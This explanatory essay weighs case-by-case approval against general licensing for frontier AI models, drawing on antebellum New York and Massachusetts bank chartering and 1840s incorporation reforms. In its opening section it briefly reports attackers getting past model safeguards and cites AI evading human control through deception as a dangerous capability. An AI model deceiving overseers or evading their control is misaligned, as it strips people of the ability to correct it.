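# Case-by-case approval and general licensing for frontier AI systems

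## Two ways to authorize a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about drug doses, while a narrower system does one job, such as recommending videos. Because the definition is relative, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Lawmakers use other terms for roughly this class. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and an American executive order of 2023 covered "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these terms are not synonyms.

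A government that wants a say over the release of these models can arrange it in two ways. Under case-by-case approval, an authority decides separately on each model or applicant before it may go ahead. The United States admits new medicines to the market like this, one product at a time. Under general licensing, anyone who meets conditions published in advance is entitled to go ahead. The driving licence is the everyday example, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, used it when he argued for AI licences: "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license." A reckless driver, he added, can lose it. (Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* quotes him, with disapproval.)

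### Why permission, and why in 2023

Most software can be released without prior approval, and courts deal with any damage afterwards. People who want a different rule for frontier models worry about harms that would be very large or irreversible. The clearest example is misuse, since a model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that sophisticated attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. It is less certain how much the models add to the actual danger. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, notes in its summary of the 2026 edition that anyone who wants to produce a biological weapon still faces practical barriers.

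Loss of control means that a system does something its operators did not intend and cannot stop. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists evading human control through deception among the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. It also stresses that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes only after the public has begun to use a model.

Both worries are harder to leave to the courts because a developer may be unable to recall a model. Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can switch the model off, but it can't do so once the weights are public. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them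 on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. They also call the open release of models an important public good, because it lowers costs and lets academics study large systems, so the objection is to releasing particular models too early.

The debate over AI licences grew quickly after Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he suggests "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, and an agency that could revoke licences. He said he was thinking more of future systems than of existing ones. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses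 of AI and saw no need for a new agency. Later that year Anderljung and colleagues, 24 contributors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, described a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly another to develop one, as a way to enforce safety standards. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities. Critics suspected a different motive. The article in Reason applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that gain from a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists morally and the bootleggers financially, and concluded that Altman might belong to both groups.

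### One developer under each design

Suppose a developer called Alder has trained a new model, Alder-1, and wants to offer it to the public. The company and the rules in this example are invented.

Under case-by-case approval, Alder first sends the authority a file containing the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, an account of the safeguards, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Alder waits while officials read the file, perhaps run their own tests, and send back questions. The authority then refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as keeping Alder-1 on Alder's own servers. In this example, Alder gets approval and releases the model. Six months later, users discover that Alder-1 gives far better help with pathogens than anyone had measured when it is connected to ordinary laboratory software. The authority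 reopens its decision and withdraws the approval, and Alder switches the model off. Alder's older models stay on sale. When Alder-2 is ready, the company sends in a new file, and the earlier approval of Alder-1 does not entitle it to approval for the new model.

Under general licensing, the conditions exist before Alder applies. The law might require every licence holder to protects its weights to a stated standard, run listed tests before each release, hold back any model that exceeds the published limits, hire an outside auditor, and report serious incidents within three days. Alder files evidence that it has the security, the staff and the auditor. The official only checks the filing against the list and must issue the licence if everything is there. If he doesn't, Alder can go to court. Once licensed, Alder runs the tests on Alder-1, the auditor signs the results, and Alder releases the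 model without a further government decision. It will release Alder-2 under the same licence.

The two designs differ most when the government wants to withdraw authorization. When the pathogen problem comes to light, the licensing official has to show that Alder broke a condition, such as by skipping a test or withholding an incident report. If Alder kept every condition and the model is dangerous anyway, the official has no grounds to revoke the licence. The government must then change the conditions for all developers, unless the rules gave it a power of recall from the start. Revoking a licence also affects Alder more than withdrawing approval for one model, because it stops everything Alder makes.

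If Alder had published the weights, neither official could effectively withdraw authorization. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to keep the legal and technical ability to roll a model back quickly, for example by not releasing weights openly until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

### Permission, unit and discretion

People who say they are for or against "licensing" may be answering any of three largely independent questions.

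One question is whether a developer needs permission at all. A state can instead require disclosure, fine a developer that breaks a safety standard, or leave victims to sue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of very large models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophes, and would have let the attorney general seek damages. But developers would not have needed an official's approval under the bill to release a model. Under de facto licensing, no law requires permission, but firms wait for it in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) applies the term to the American clearances of 2026.

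Licensing rules can attach to the model or to the developer. Anderljung and colleagues left this choice open in a footnote, saying that one could license "either the activity or the entity". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the developer. It criticizes compute thresholds, which bring a model under the law once its training has used more than a set amount of computation (10^26 operations in SB 1047). That amount was always a rough proxy for danger. In September 2024, shortly before the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. It is also hard to define what counts as training.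 For example, if a developer uses one model to write practice material for the next, it is unclear whether the computation behind that material counts. Different states could decide this differently, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose entity-based regulation, which would cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. It would regulate their conduct as a whole, including matters that are not properties of any model, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff. This approach seems better suited to an industry of five to ten American firms, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on its systems. However, it would miss a small firm that developed a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold.

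Case-by-case approval and general licensing can each apply to either models or developers. In Alder's story, case-by-case approval applies to models and general licensing to developers. But a government could also decide individually which companies may train frontier models, which is a case-by-case decision about developers. Or it could let anyone sell any model that passes a published set of tests, which is a general rule about models.

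That leaves discretion, the freedom of an official or legislature to grant or refuse approval when no published rule settles the answer. The proposals of two witnesses in 2023 differed on this more than they seemed to. Marcus wanted a developer to "make a safety case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms" to get a licence. Weighing benefits against harms takes judgment, and two honest reviewers could reach different decisions. Altman described specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, with independent experts judging whether it had met stated thresholds. Each decision would still concern a single model, but published standards would bind it, and an authority that must approve every model that passes has little room for favouritism or whim. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes the same type of deployment licence, which a developer would get and keep by demonstrating compliance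 with specified safety standards.

General rules can be strict. A legislature could publish conditions so severe that only two companies, or none, can meet them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their own proposal is compatible with anything from light duties to stringent ones.

How far published standards can bind anyone depends on how good the tests are. Smith (2024) wrote in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy" and that even leading developers were finding safety problems in models already on the market. Without a reliable test, a rule tends to use words like "safe" or "adequate", which give whoever interprets them the discretion that the rule was meant to remove. But a new kind of model may make a precise test irrelevant, as o1 did to the compute threshold.

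### Hardware, training, deployment

Under either design, a government must also decide when a developer needs a licence. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, separates three stages and uses Microsoft and OpenAI to illustrate them. Microsoft, which supplies the computers, would need a licence for its data centres. OpenAI would need a second licence to train a model in one of them, and a third to deploy it. A government could also combine these into a single licence that the developer obtains before training and keeps as long as it behaves well, or require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer trained the model. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, use nearly the same three stages, which they call hardware, creation and dissemination, and conclude that the American government would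 almost certainly need new legislation for a full regime.

A licence might treat the release of a model's weights differently from access through an API, a connection that lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's machines. Unlike the release of weights, API access can be reversed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a separate approval for each under approval regulation, which bars a product from the market until the developer has done required tests and a regulator has accepted the results.

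The main reason to require authorization before deployment is the risk of theft. If a model is trained in a badly secured data centre, a foreign state could steal it before the developer has applied to release anything. Anderljung and colleagues add that developers use new models internally and try them on small groups first, so harm could begin before the official release. But an authority deciding on a training run has no finished model to examine, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training. An inspector can still check locks, access controls and staff vetting against a list. General licensing therefore looks more natural at the first two stages, and the case for a separate decision on each model is strongest at the third, when there is a finished model to test.

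### The charter comparison and four tests

American states have used both case-by-case approval and general licensing for corporations. Until the mid-nineteenth century, most states created each company by special charter, a separate act of the legislature that set the company's powers. In New York, political favour did much to decide who received a bank charter until 1838. The states later turned to general incorporation laws, which let any group form a corporation by filing papers and meeting stated conditions. Decades of results survive from both systems. The comparison with AI is loose because a charter gave a business its legal existence, whereas an AI licence is mainly about danger. A court can also dissolve a bad company, but nobody can recall published weights. Banks are the closest parallel, since a failed bank's notes hurt people who had never dealt with it.

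The same four tests apply to banks and AI models. One is favouritism, or whether an applicant's connections or politics affect the decision. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, predicted in 2026 that a regulatory choke point for AI "will inevitably become a tool of political power". That prediction is about regulators' discretion, and we can partly check it against the record of earlier permit systems.

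Entry is about whether an unknown firm can get permission on the same terms as an established one, and whether it can afford to. A fixed compliance cost burdens the smallest applicants most, which is why Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies. Low discretion doesn't guarantee open entry, as the severe general rule showed.

Oversight is effective if the authority learns of dangers and can act on them. A regime might treat every applicant alike and admit them all within a week, yet provide no useful oversight. Effective oversight depends heavily on who understands the technology. Smith found that expertise was concentrated in industry and academia, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator that knows much less than the firms it supervises may end up serving their interests.

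Speed includes both how long it takes to get a decision and how long it takes to update an outdated rule. A rough yardstick for AI is the lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones, which the *International AI Safety Report* put at less than a year in November 2025. A year-long review would hold a closed model back until models of similar ability were free to download, unless the authority could restrict those too.

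## New York bank charters and political favour, to 1838

Anyone who wanted to open a bank in New York in 1810 needed a special charter from the state legislature. The charter fixed the bank's capital and usually expired after a set number of years, when the owners had to apply again. The legislators had about as much discretion as case-by-case approval can give.

### What a charter gave a bank

Merchants could already pool their money in a partnership, but incorporation let them hold property in common, go to court more easily, and raise large sums from many investors, who risked less if the business failed (Bodenhorn 2006, *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York*). But bank charters also carried many restrictions, and they often withdrew the investors' protection if fraud or incompetent management caused the bank to fail.

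Much of the charter's value came from a separate law. In 1804 New York passed a restraining act that barred unincorporated firms from banking, which turned the charter from a convenience into a requirement. The Merchants' Bank in New York City had opened as a partnership the year before, and it now needed a charter from the legislature to continue. According to Chest of Books' *The Bank of the Manhattan Company*, it got one on 26 March 1805. Massachusetts had prohibited unchartered banks from issuing notes in 1799. Banks of the period lent by issuing their own notes, which were paper promises to pay coin that circulated as money. *Banks, Politics, and Political Parties* (Lu and Wallis, 2017) shows a marked rise in Massachusetts charters from 1801 to 1803.

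Between 1784 and 1811, New York passed several general laws for nonprofit bodies such as churches and schools, but none for banks. The law for churches promised every denomination equal treatment.

The founders of a proposed bank first petitioned the legislature for a charter, and a delegation of "interested citizens" often delivered the petition in person. In the Assembly, the lower house, an eight-member banking committee could turn the petition into a bill or take no action. A bill then had to pass both houses. According to Bodenhorn, the Assembly received 535 petitions between 1830 and 1837. Its committees reported 236 bills, the Assembly passed 134 of them, and only 53 charters became law, with none in 1835 or 1837.

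A promoter could also seek banking powers in a charter for another business. In 1799 the Manhattan Company sought a charter to supply New York City with water, and one clause let it go into banking. According to Project Gutenberg's *Bank of the Manhattan Company, Chartered 1799*, opponents tried to defeat the bill because of that clause, but the city badly needed water and the bill passed.

### How scarce charters became free shares

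Shares in New York's city banks regularly sold for 25 to 30 percent above face value. Suppose a new bank sells its shares at $100 each, and a week later people will pay $125 for them because the state has so few banks. The extra $25 comes from a rent, which is income beyond what it would take to attract the owner's money, earned because competitors can't enter the business.

The promoters can't collect the rent without a charter, and legislators don't have to grant one, so the promoters have a reason to offer them part of the rent. The easiest way to do this is to promise them shares. The promise costs the promoters nothing if the bill fails, and the legislator gains only if it passes. Since most petitions failed, this suited the promoters better than paying cash. If one party controls the votes, it can take over the bargaining from individual members, decide which groups get banks and who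 gets the shares, and expect loyalty in return.

The New York State Bank of Albany received its charter in 1803, and the Museum of Political Corruption's *Banks and Charters* lists it among the banks that bribed legislators with shares. The next year, during the fight over the Merchants' Bank, a state senator was found to have promised shares to two other senators. He had also guaranteed that they could sell the shares at a substantial premium once the charter passed, which made the gift nearly equivalent to a cash payment.

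In 1812 an application for a bank charter became a public scandal. A group of Federalists wanted a charter for the Bank of America in New York City, with a capital of $6 million, six times that of the city's largest bank. Their opponents, Thomas Jefferson's Republicans, dominated the legislature, so the petitioners hired two prominent Republicans, David Thomas and Solomon Southwick, as lobbyists, and then several more. In March Governor Tompkins sent the legislature home for sixty days. He accused four assemblymen and a senator of taking bribes from the bank's lobbyists and told the attorney general to investigate. One of the bank's agents, a former clergyman, went to the state penitentiary. Thomas and Southwick stood trial but went free after the main witnesses, a senator and the Speaker of the Assembly, refused to testify. Shortly after the legislature returned, both houses approved the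 charter.

Many legislators saw little wrong with taking shares. Erastus Root, who sat in the Assembly for much of the period, said that no one would hesitate "from motives of delicacy" to offer a member free shares in a proposed bank. Some members thought shares differed from a bribe because the holder took a risk. A law forbade members to vote on a charter in which they had a personal interest, and biographies of several leading politicians show that they scrupulously obeyed it after accepting shares for their influence. In the early 1830s the state indicted Alvah Bebee for bribing an assemblyman. His lawyer complained that others had done the same openly, and the Assembly let Bebee off with a solemn reprimand.

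### Van Buren's party and the two-thirds rule

The men who rewrote New York's constitution in 1821 tried to make charters harder to buy by requiring a two-thirds majority in both houses for every bank charter. Supporters expected that only deserving bankers would get through, while critics replied that promoters would just have to persuade more members, by whatever means. The effect on bribery is unknown, but charters became scarce. The legislature granted 12 between 1821 and 1828, and none in four of those years. This scarcity would have meant larger rents for those who had a charter.

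By then Martin Van Buren, a state senator and later president of the United States, had turned quarrelsome Republican factions into a disciplined political machine, known to its friends as the Bucktails and to its enemies as the Albany Regency. It became New York's Democratic Party. It controlled thousands of local appointments, down to justices of the peace, and dismissed appointees who did not work for the party. Wallis (2017), in *On the Nature of Limits in the Concept of Limited Government*, points out that only the Bucktails could come near the two-thirds vote required for a charter, so they alone could grant charters, and they could also block everyone else's.

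Wallis (2006), in *The Concept of Systematic Corruption in American History*, distinguishes two kinds of corruption that people now tend to conflate. In venal corruption, private interests buy officials, as the Merchants' Bank's promoters did. In systematic corruption, politicians deliberately limit entry to a valuable business and give the rents to chosen people, which binds those people to the coalition that keeps the politicians in power. Eighteenth-century British critics of the Crown feared systematic corruption more, because they thought the king's ministers were using pensions, offices and Bank of England stock to buy a majority in Parliament. Wallis calls the Regency's bank charters a classic case, in which the party gave charters to its allies, the bankers supported the party with money, and the party kept control of the state.

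The two kinds of corruption need different remedies. Bribery can be prosecuted, at least if the witnesses will talk, but a majority that votes for its friends' banks may not be breaking any law. Bodenhorn finds that the Regency's leaders did not enrich themselves, because they understood that voters would turn on them if they did, but they let their supporters do so. The two-thirds rule was meant to remedy venal corruption, but it made systematic corruption easier.

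By the end of 1828 the scarcity threatened the party too. Thirty of the state's forty banks had charters that would expire within five years. Van Buren, who had just won the governorship, answered with the Safety Fund Act of 1829. Banks with new or renewed charters had to pay into a common fund, which would repay noteholders and depositors if a member bank failed. The act also set common charter conditions and created bank commissioners to oversee the industry. Legislators who had feared that a bad banker would harm the public could now vote for charters with less worry. From 1829 to 1836 the legislature granted 64 new charters and renewed 29. The share of counties without a bank fell from about two-thirds in 1830 to just over a quarter in 1837.

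This increased entry into banking and, on paper, improved oversight. But Bodenhorn argues that promoters won charters more for their political skill than for their business skill, and eleven of the Safety Fund banks eventually failed. The act was not meant to end favouritism either. The original proposal of 1828 would have let anyone open a bank and required bonds as security for its notes. Van Buren rejected those parts because they would have left the party with no more charters to give away.

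The lists of shareholders show the favouritism most clearly. From 1811 each charter appointed commissioners to distribute the new bank's shares, and they could take some themselves. When the Jefferson County Bank of Watertown opened its books in 1836, more than 500 people subscribed for its 12,000 shares. Five of the nine commissioners were Bucktails, and their plan for distributing the shares prevailed. Each of the nine took the legal maximum of 250 shares, and seven other men took 7,695 between them, so sixteen people held about 83 percent of the bank. By the time officials investigated, 36 men held all of it. The state's bank commissioners reported these figures and suggested that the case was typical. The Regency had appointed these officials, so their report is stronger evidence than anything in the opposition press.

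Bodenhorn (2021), in *The Political Distribution of Economic Privilege in Van Buren's New York*, adds that the party used fewer elected officials as share commissioners over time and grew reluctant to name the commissioners in the acts. That would have distanced the leaders from the self-dealing while it continued. The historian Brian Murphy doubts that banks were as partisan as this account suggests, since few financiers would turn down a profitable loan because of the borrower's party. Bodenhorn replies that capital was short, so a banker with more good applicants than money could choose among them by party and lose nothing. This is plausible, but the direct evidence on lending in New York is mostly anecdotal and much weaker than the evidence on shares.

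The legislature made one more reform in 1837, ordering new banks to sell their shares at public auction to residents of the bank's own county. Each buyer could take no more than five shares on the first day and ten afterwards, and could not resell them until three months after the bank had raised all its capital. These rules might well have spread shares among more buyers, but the legislature would still have decided which banks could exist. The rules were never tested, because New York issued no more special bank charters.

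### Three explanations of the 1838 Act

In April 1838 New York passed the Free Banking Act, which let anyone obtain a bank charter through an administrative procedure if they deposited security for the full value of the bank's notes. Officials now checked applications against a list of conditions, and the legislature no longer rationed charters.

Historians long gave two reasons for the act, often together. One was the populism of President Andrew Jackson's followers, who resented privilege and wanted the government to stay out of business. The other was the panic of 1837, in which banks stopped paying coin for their notes. On this view, legislators who misunderstood the crisis hoped that more banks would print more money and stop prices from falling. Bodenhorn thinks both accounts are inadequate and argues that the act grew out of a long revolt against corrupt politics and the privileges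 that went with it.

His best argument against the inflationary account is that the idea predates the panic, so the panic can't have been its source. Legislative commissions had studied similar proposals in 1825 and 1828. In December 1836 Azariah Flagg, a senior figure in the Regency, wrote in the party's own newspaper that the banking law abridged "the fair business rights of individuals". The following month Governor William Marcy, another Regency man, called the system "unquestionably injurious".

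Populism is harder to rule out as an explanation, but Bodenhorn mostly attributes it to aspiring businesspeople rather than the poor. In September 1826 William Morgan, a stonemason in western New York who had threatened to publish the secrets of the Freemasons, was kidnapped and disappeared. Several suspects were Masons with Regency connections, and sheriffs and prosecutors were slow to act. The outrage led to the formation of an Anti-Masonic Party, whose complaints widened from the courts to privilege in general, including politically favoured corporations. The party's support was stronger in townships with more improved land and denser population, which suggests that it was not a movement of poor farmers who wanted cheap money. Its leaders came from the middle and upper ranks of regions that lacked banks and canals, and they expected to do business if they could get credit. The Loco-Focos,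 a faction of New York City Democrats who were mostly tradesmen and small entrepreneurs, also attacked chartered banks.

Even so, two reform bills failed in the state senate in 1837, largely because the attorney general thought they would create corporations without the two-thirds vote that the constitution required. That requirement, adopted in 1821 to clean up the chartering system, was now protecting it. That autumn the Whigs, the new national party opposed to Jackson, defeated the Democrats in the legislative elections. A senate committee soon declared the chartering system "utterly at war with equal rights and free government". A coalition of Whigs and Loco-Focos passed the act, and Marcy, who still disliked it in private, signed it.

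*Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2004), an earlier draft of the published chapter, called free banking "the progeny of the corruption associated with bank chartering". The published chapter instead makes a long-standing demand for economic freedom the ultimate cause. This more cautious view seems right. Legislators had been taking bank shares since 1803, so corruption alone can't explain why reform came 35 years later. Bodenhorn also measures public anger partly by the number of hostile editorials, above all in the *Albany Evening Journal*, the opposition's leading newspaper, which had a political motive to keep covering the subject. Merchants in counties without a bank would also have wanted free entry even if legislators had been honest.

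Experience in other states partly supports him. People in Ohio, Indiana and Kentucky wanted credit just as badly, but only Michigan, which quickly repealed its law, and Georgia joined New York in adopting free banking before 1849, so a shortage of banks was evidently not enough to bring it about. But New York also had the lucky accident of the Morgan affair, and one state's history can't show how much each factor contributed.

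The panic probably explains the date of the reform, since it helped to put the Whigs in power. Corruption explains the reform's form better than its timing. New Yorkers who merely wanted more banks were already getting them from the Safety Fund legislature, which chartered twelve in 1836 alone, but more charters could not end the party's control over who would own them.

### How Massachusetts opened banking without a general law

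Massachusetts had much the same problem at first. Lu and Wallis matched the names of bank presidents and directors to biographies of state legislators, and found that over 70 percent of the bankers they could identify before 1812 sat in the legislature at some point in their lives. Most were Federalists. In 1810 they could identify only three of the 23 banks as belonging to Democratic-Republicans, who held roughly 40 percent of the legislative seats. The Crowninshields were among Salem's most prominent families, and one of them would soon be Secretary of the Navy, but the legislature for years rejected their group's petitions for a bank.

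In 1811 the Democratic-Republicans won both houses and the governorship. They gave the Salem group its charter and created the State Bank in Boston, three times as large as any existing bank. Eleven of its twelve directors were Democratic-Republican legislators. The party then refused to renew the Federalist banks' charters, all but one of which would expire in 1812, and for a few months 22 banks faced closure.

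The Massachusetts Federalists won back the governorship and the lower house in 1812 and saved their banks. They took no revenge and renewed the charters on the terms their opponents had written for the State Bank, including a tax on bank capital that would apply equally to all later banks. In the following years the legislature chartered banks of either party. An act of 1829 imposed the same rules on every new or renewed charter and extended any new privilege granted to one bank to all of them. By 1830 Massachusetts had 4.7 percent of the country's people and 20 percent of its banks.

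The Massachusetts legislature still voted on every charter and could have refused any of them, so the change must have come from its members' incentives. Lu and Wallis suggest that each party had seen how easily the other could destroy its banks. Power could change hands at Massachusetts's annual elections, whereas the Regency in New York had less reason to fear retaliation. Massachusetts also drew over 60 percent of its revenue from the tax on bank capital in the decade from 1825, so even a legislator with no interest in banking could see that another bank meant more money for projects he cared about. New York raised comparatively little from its banks because the rents went to party members, who did not want to return them as taxes.

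Open entry in Massachusetts had limits. Even in the 1850s, 44 percent of the state's bankers served in the legislature at some time, and nearly every bank had a present, past or future legislator as its president or on its board. Lu and Wallis conclude that every elite group that wanted a bank got one. They did not trace individual petitions, so the legislature may have turned away people without connections, or such people may not have bothered to apply. There can't have been many of them waiting, though, because only four banks asked for charters under the general banking law that Massachusetts passed in the early 1850s.

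## State constitutions and general incorporation, 1842 to 1852

New York and Massachusetts opened up banking after fights over who would own the banks. In many other states the change came after the state government ran out of money. Wallis, in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*, counts twelve states that wrote new constitutions between 1842 and 1852. He says that all of them but Virginia made it harder for the legislature to borrow and also required it to pass general incorporation laws. (Kentucky fits less well than he says, since his own appendix lists nothing about corporations in its constitution.) Wallis says no earlier economic history had connected the two changes. He argues that corporate charters had become a way to pay for public works without taxes.

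### Canals and banks without new taxes

A canal raises the value of nearby land, but a general tax to pay for it falls on the whole state. Most districts would pay the tax without benefiting, so most legislators would vote against the canal. Farmers along the Hudson and on Long Island opposed New York's Erie Canal for this reason. The state couldn't afford to win over all such districts by building them canals too.

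One way to finance a project was to tax the people who gained from it, which Wallis calls benefit taxation. New York's canal law provided for a surcharge on property within 25 miles of the canal if the tolls fell short, according to *States, Not Nation* (Lamoreaux and Wallis 2016). But the canal earned so much that New York never collected the surcharge and suspended its property tax in the 1820s. Several other states, and later New York itself, concluded that a good project needed no new tax.

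Wallis calls what the states did next taxless finance. Taxes did not rise when the work began, and taxpayers owed money only if the project failed. A state could give a private company a charter with valuable privileges and leave it to raise the capital. New Jersey promised the Camden and Amboy railroad that no competitor would get a parallel route between New York and Philadelphia, and the company guaranteed the state at least $30,000 a year in return. Other states borrowed on their own credit, put the money into a chartered bank, and expected the bank's dividends to cover the interest. Where a canal was too big for any private company, the state built it and borrowed enough extra to pay the interest until the tolls came in.

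Wallis uses a formula to explain why legislators liked this. Let *t* be a district's share of state taxes, *M* the profit the state hopes to make, *C* the cost that taxpayers must cover if the project fails, and *s* the probability that it succeeds. A district that gets no canal or bank of its own can expect to gain *tMs* in lower taxes and lose *tC*(1 − *s*) in higher ones. Its legislator should vote yes if *Ms* is greater than *C*(1 − *s*). Because *t* cancels, legislators from these districts will all vote the same way if they agree about the odds.

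Mississippi twice issued bonds to fund banks. In 1830 it bought $2 million of stock in the Planters' Bank, and in 1838 it lent the Union Bank $5 million in state bonds. Both charters required the banks to make the payments on the bonds. If legislators hoped for a profit of $1 million and failure would lose the full $7 million, a county without a bank would come out ahead, on average, as long as the chance of failure was below one in eight. That probably seemed a safe bet, since the state had received regular dividends on its bank holdings since the early 1820s.

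A financial panic in October 1839 began a depression that lasted into 1843. Banks across the South and West stopped paying coin for their notes, and land prices fell. By mid-1840 bondholders were demanding that Mississippi honour its pledge. The debt was $18.62 per inhabitant, about the same as Indiana's, but Mississippi had never expected its taxpayers to contribute anything. It defaulted and then repudiated the bonds.

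By the summer of 1842, eight states and the Territory of Florida had stopped paying interest on their debts. Pennsylvania, which had borrowed mostly for canals and railroads, owed $33 million. New York, Ohio and Alabama narrowly avoided default.

### Why the rules on debt and charters changed together

The delegates who rewrote the state constitutions had to decide whether bad people or bad rules had caused the disaster. In 1836, Indiana had authorized $10 million in bonds at 5 percent when its budget was about $50,000 a year, so the annual interest would be ten times the budget. Yet delegates of both parties at its 1850 convention mostly blamed the system. Judge Kilgore, who had voted for the bonds, joked that he seemed to be the last surviving legislator who had, since the others had lost their memories. He thought voters would have stopped the scheme early if the law had required a direct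 tax to pay for it. Another delegate recalled political leaders promising "that the debt would pay itself".

These speeches, the clearest complaints about taxless finance, are Wallis's best evidence that people at the time understood the problem as he does. But they come from Indiana, which had only partly used taxless finance. Wallis classes the state's canals mainly as benefit taxation, because the legislature changed the property tax in 1836 so that districts near the canals would pay more. He mentions only in a footnote that Indiana also planned to pay the early interest with borrowed money.

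New Jersey's constitution of 1844 became the model for limits on state borrowing. To raise the state's debt above $100,000 in peacetime, the legislature had to pass a law that stated a single purpose for the loan and named the revenue that would repay it within 35 years. A majority of voters had to approve the law before it took effect, and the legislature could not repeal it until the state had repaid the debt. States could still borrow to build canals under these limits, but voters would see the tax before the state sold any bonds.

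Most of the new constitutions also barred the state from lending its credit to companies or buying their shares, because a limit on borrowing alone would have left other forms of taxless finance available. To prevent deals like the one with the Camden and Amboy, they required general incorporation laws and usually restricted special charters, so the legislature had few exclusive privileges to exchange for money or support.

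Wallis finds that solidly Democratic states were the least likely to adopt these reforms, although historians have sometimes credited the Democrats, who attacked corporate privilege more loudly than the Whigs did. Two of the eight solidly Democratic states changed their constitutions, compared with five of the eleven that leaned Whig and five of the six where the parties were evenly matched. Louisiana adopted nearly the same clauses under the Whigs in 1845 and under the Democrats in 1851.

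The debt crisis explains more, since six of the nine governments that defaulted eventually restricted their borrowing, compared with six of the other nineteen in Wallis's table. The other three that defaulted, Mississippi, Arkansas and Florida, changed nothing. Wallis suggests that the crisis in those three involved ordinary bribery and fraud, so people there had individuals to blame, but he doesn't set out the evidence.

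### What the early general laws required

General incorporation laws for business were older than the crisis. Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, searched the statutes of every state and organized territory up to 1860 for general laws covering manufacturers, and found eight that the standard list had missed. The earliest general law for manufacturers was New York's act of 1811, passed when American trade restrictions had cut off many imports and people were rushing to set up factories. New York had chartered only three manufacturing companies before 1809, then chartered 25 in two years.

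Under the 1811 act, founders gave a government office a certificate describing their company, and the company existed once the office recorded the certificate. But the act covered only listed industries. A company could have at most $100,000 in capital and last at most twenty years. It could have at most nine directors, all of them shareholders, and a director who moved out of the state lost his seat. Each share carried one vote. The act limited shareholders' liability "to the extent of their respective shares", which the courts eventually took to mean that a shareholder could lose the value of his shares and then the same amount again. Anyone who wanted to build a $150,000 mill, or enter a business not on the list, still had to ask the legislature for a special charter.

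Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied New York's act between 1812 and 1824, but all three later repealed their versions. Hilt leaves the reasons for the repeals to further research. Adoption became common only after 1845. By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had a general law for manufacturers.

These laws differed widely. Iowa's law of 1847 let even a single person incorporate, and it imposed no rules about directors, voting or the amount of capital. Neighboring Wisconsin's law of 1849 made shareholders liable for all of the company's debts and gave each shareholder one vote, however many shares he held. Wisconsin dropped both rules in 1858. Jacksonian Democrats controlled both legislatures when these laws passed, but Hilt thinks the Iowans wanted to end corporate privilege by giving it to everyone, while the Wisconsin legislators wanted to restrain corporations. Of the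 27 laws in force in 1860, 41 percent capped a company's capital, 48 percent limited its debts, and 55 percent required an annual report.

Some of the laws were general only in name. In Mississippi the governor could withhold his approval from a new company "if deemed expedient by him", and Louisiana and Virginia gave judges similar powers. An applicant could meet every published condition and still be refused at one official's discretion, as under case-by-case approval. Georgia reserved its law for "free white citizens" and their associates, and Maryland's barred free Black people from forming corporations.

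A state could grant charters generously without a general law. States that still had no general law in 1860 had granted an average of 0.117 business charters per 100 people by 1840, compared with 0.052 in the states that adopted one. Rhode Island was among the generous states and is one of the eleven states Wallis counts as reformers, although Hilt found that it still had no general law for manufacturers in 1860. Massachusetts had been similarly generous with bank charters. Hilt warns that a simple comparison of the two groups will understate the effect of general laws, because the states without them were already granting charters unusually freely.

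### Special charters on better terms

A general law also changed little if a well-connected company could get a better charter from the legislature. In *States, Not Nation*, Lamoreaux and Wallis (2021) write that the general laws "actually did little to curb" special charters. Pennsylvania passed a general law for manufacturers in 1849, but five years later fewer than a dozen companies had used it. In 1855 alone, the legislature passed 196 private bills that created business corporations or amended their charters.

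A special charter could allow a company more capital, a longer life or a protected route than the general law did, and legislators could give it to their supporters. This gave them a reason to keep the general law strict, since generous standard terms would have made their favours worth less. It is hard to show that they acted on this motive, because many people sincerely feared large corporations and could have wanted strict terms for that reason. A licensing law for frontier AI would have the same weakness if a developer could negotiate easier terms with the government.

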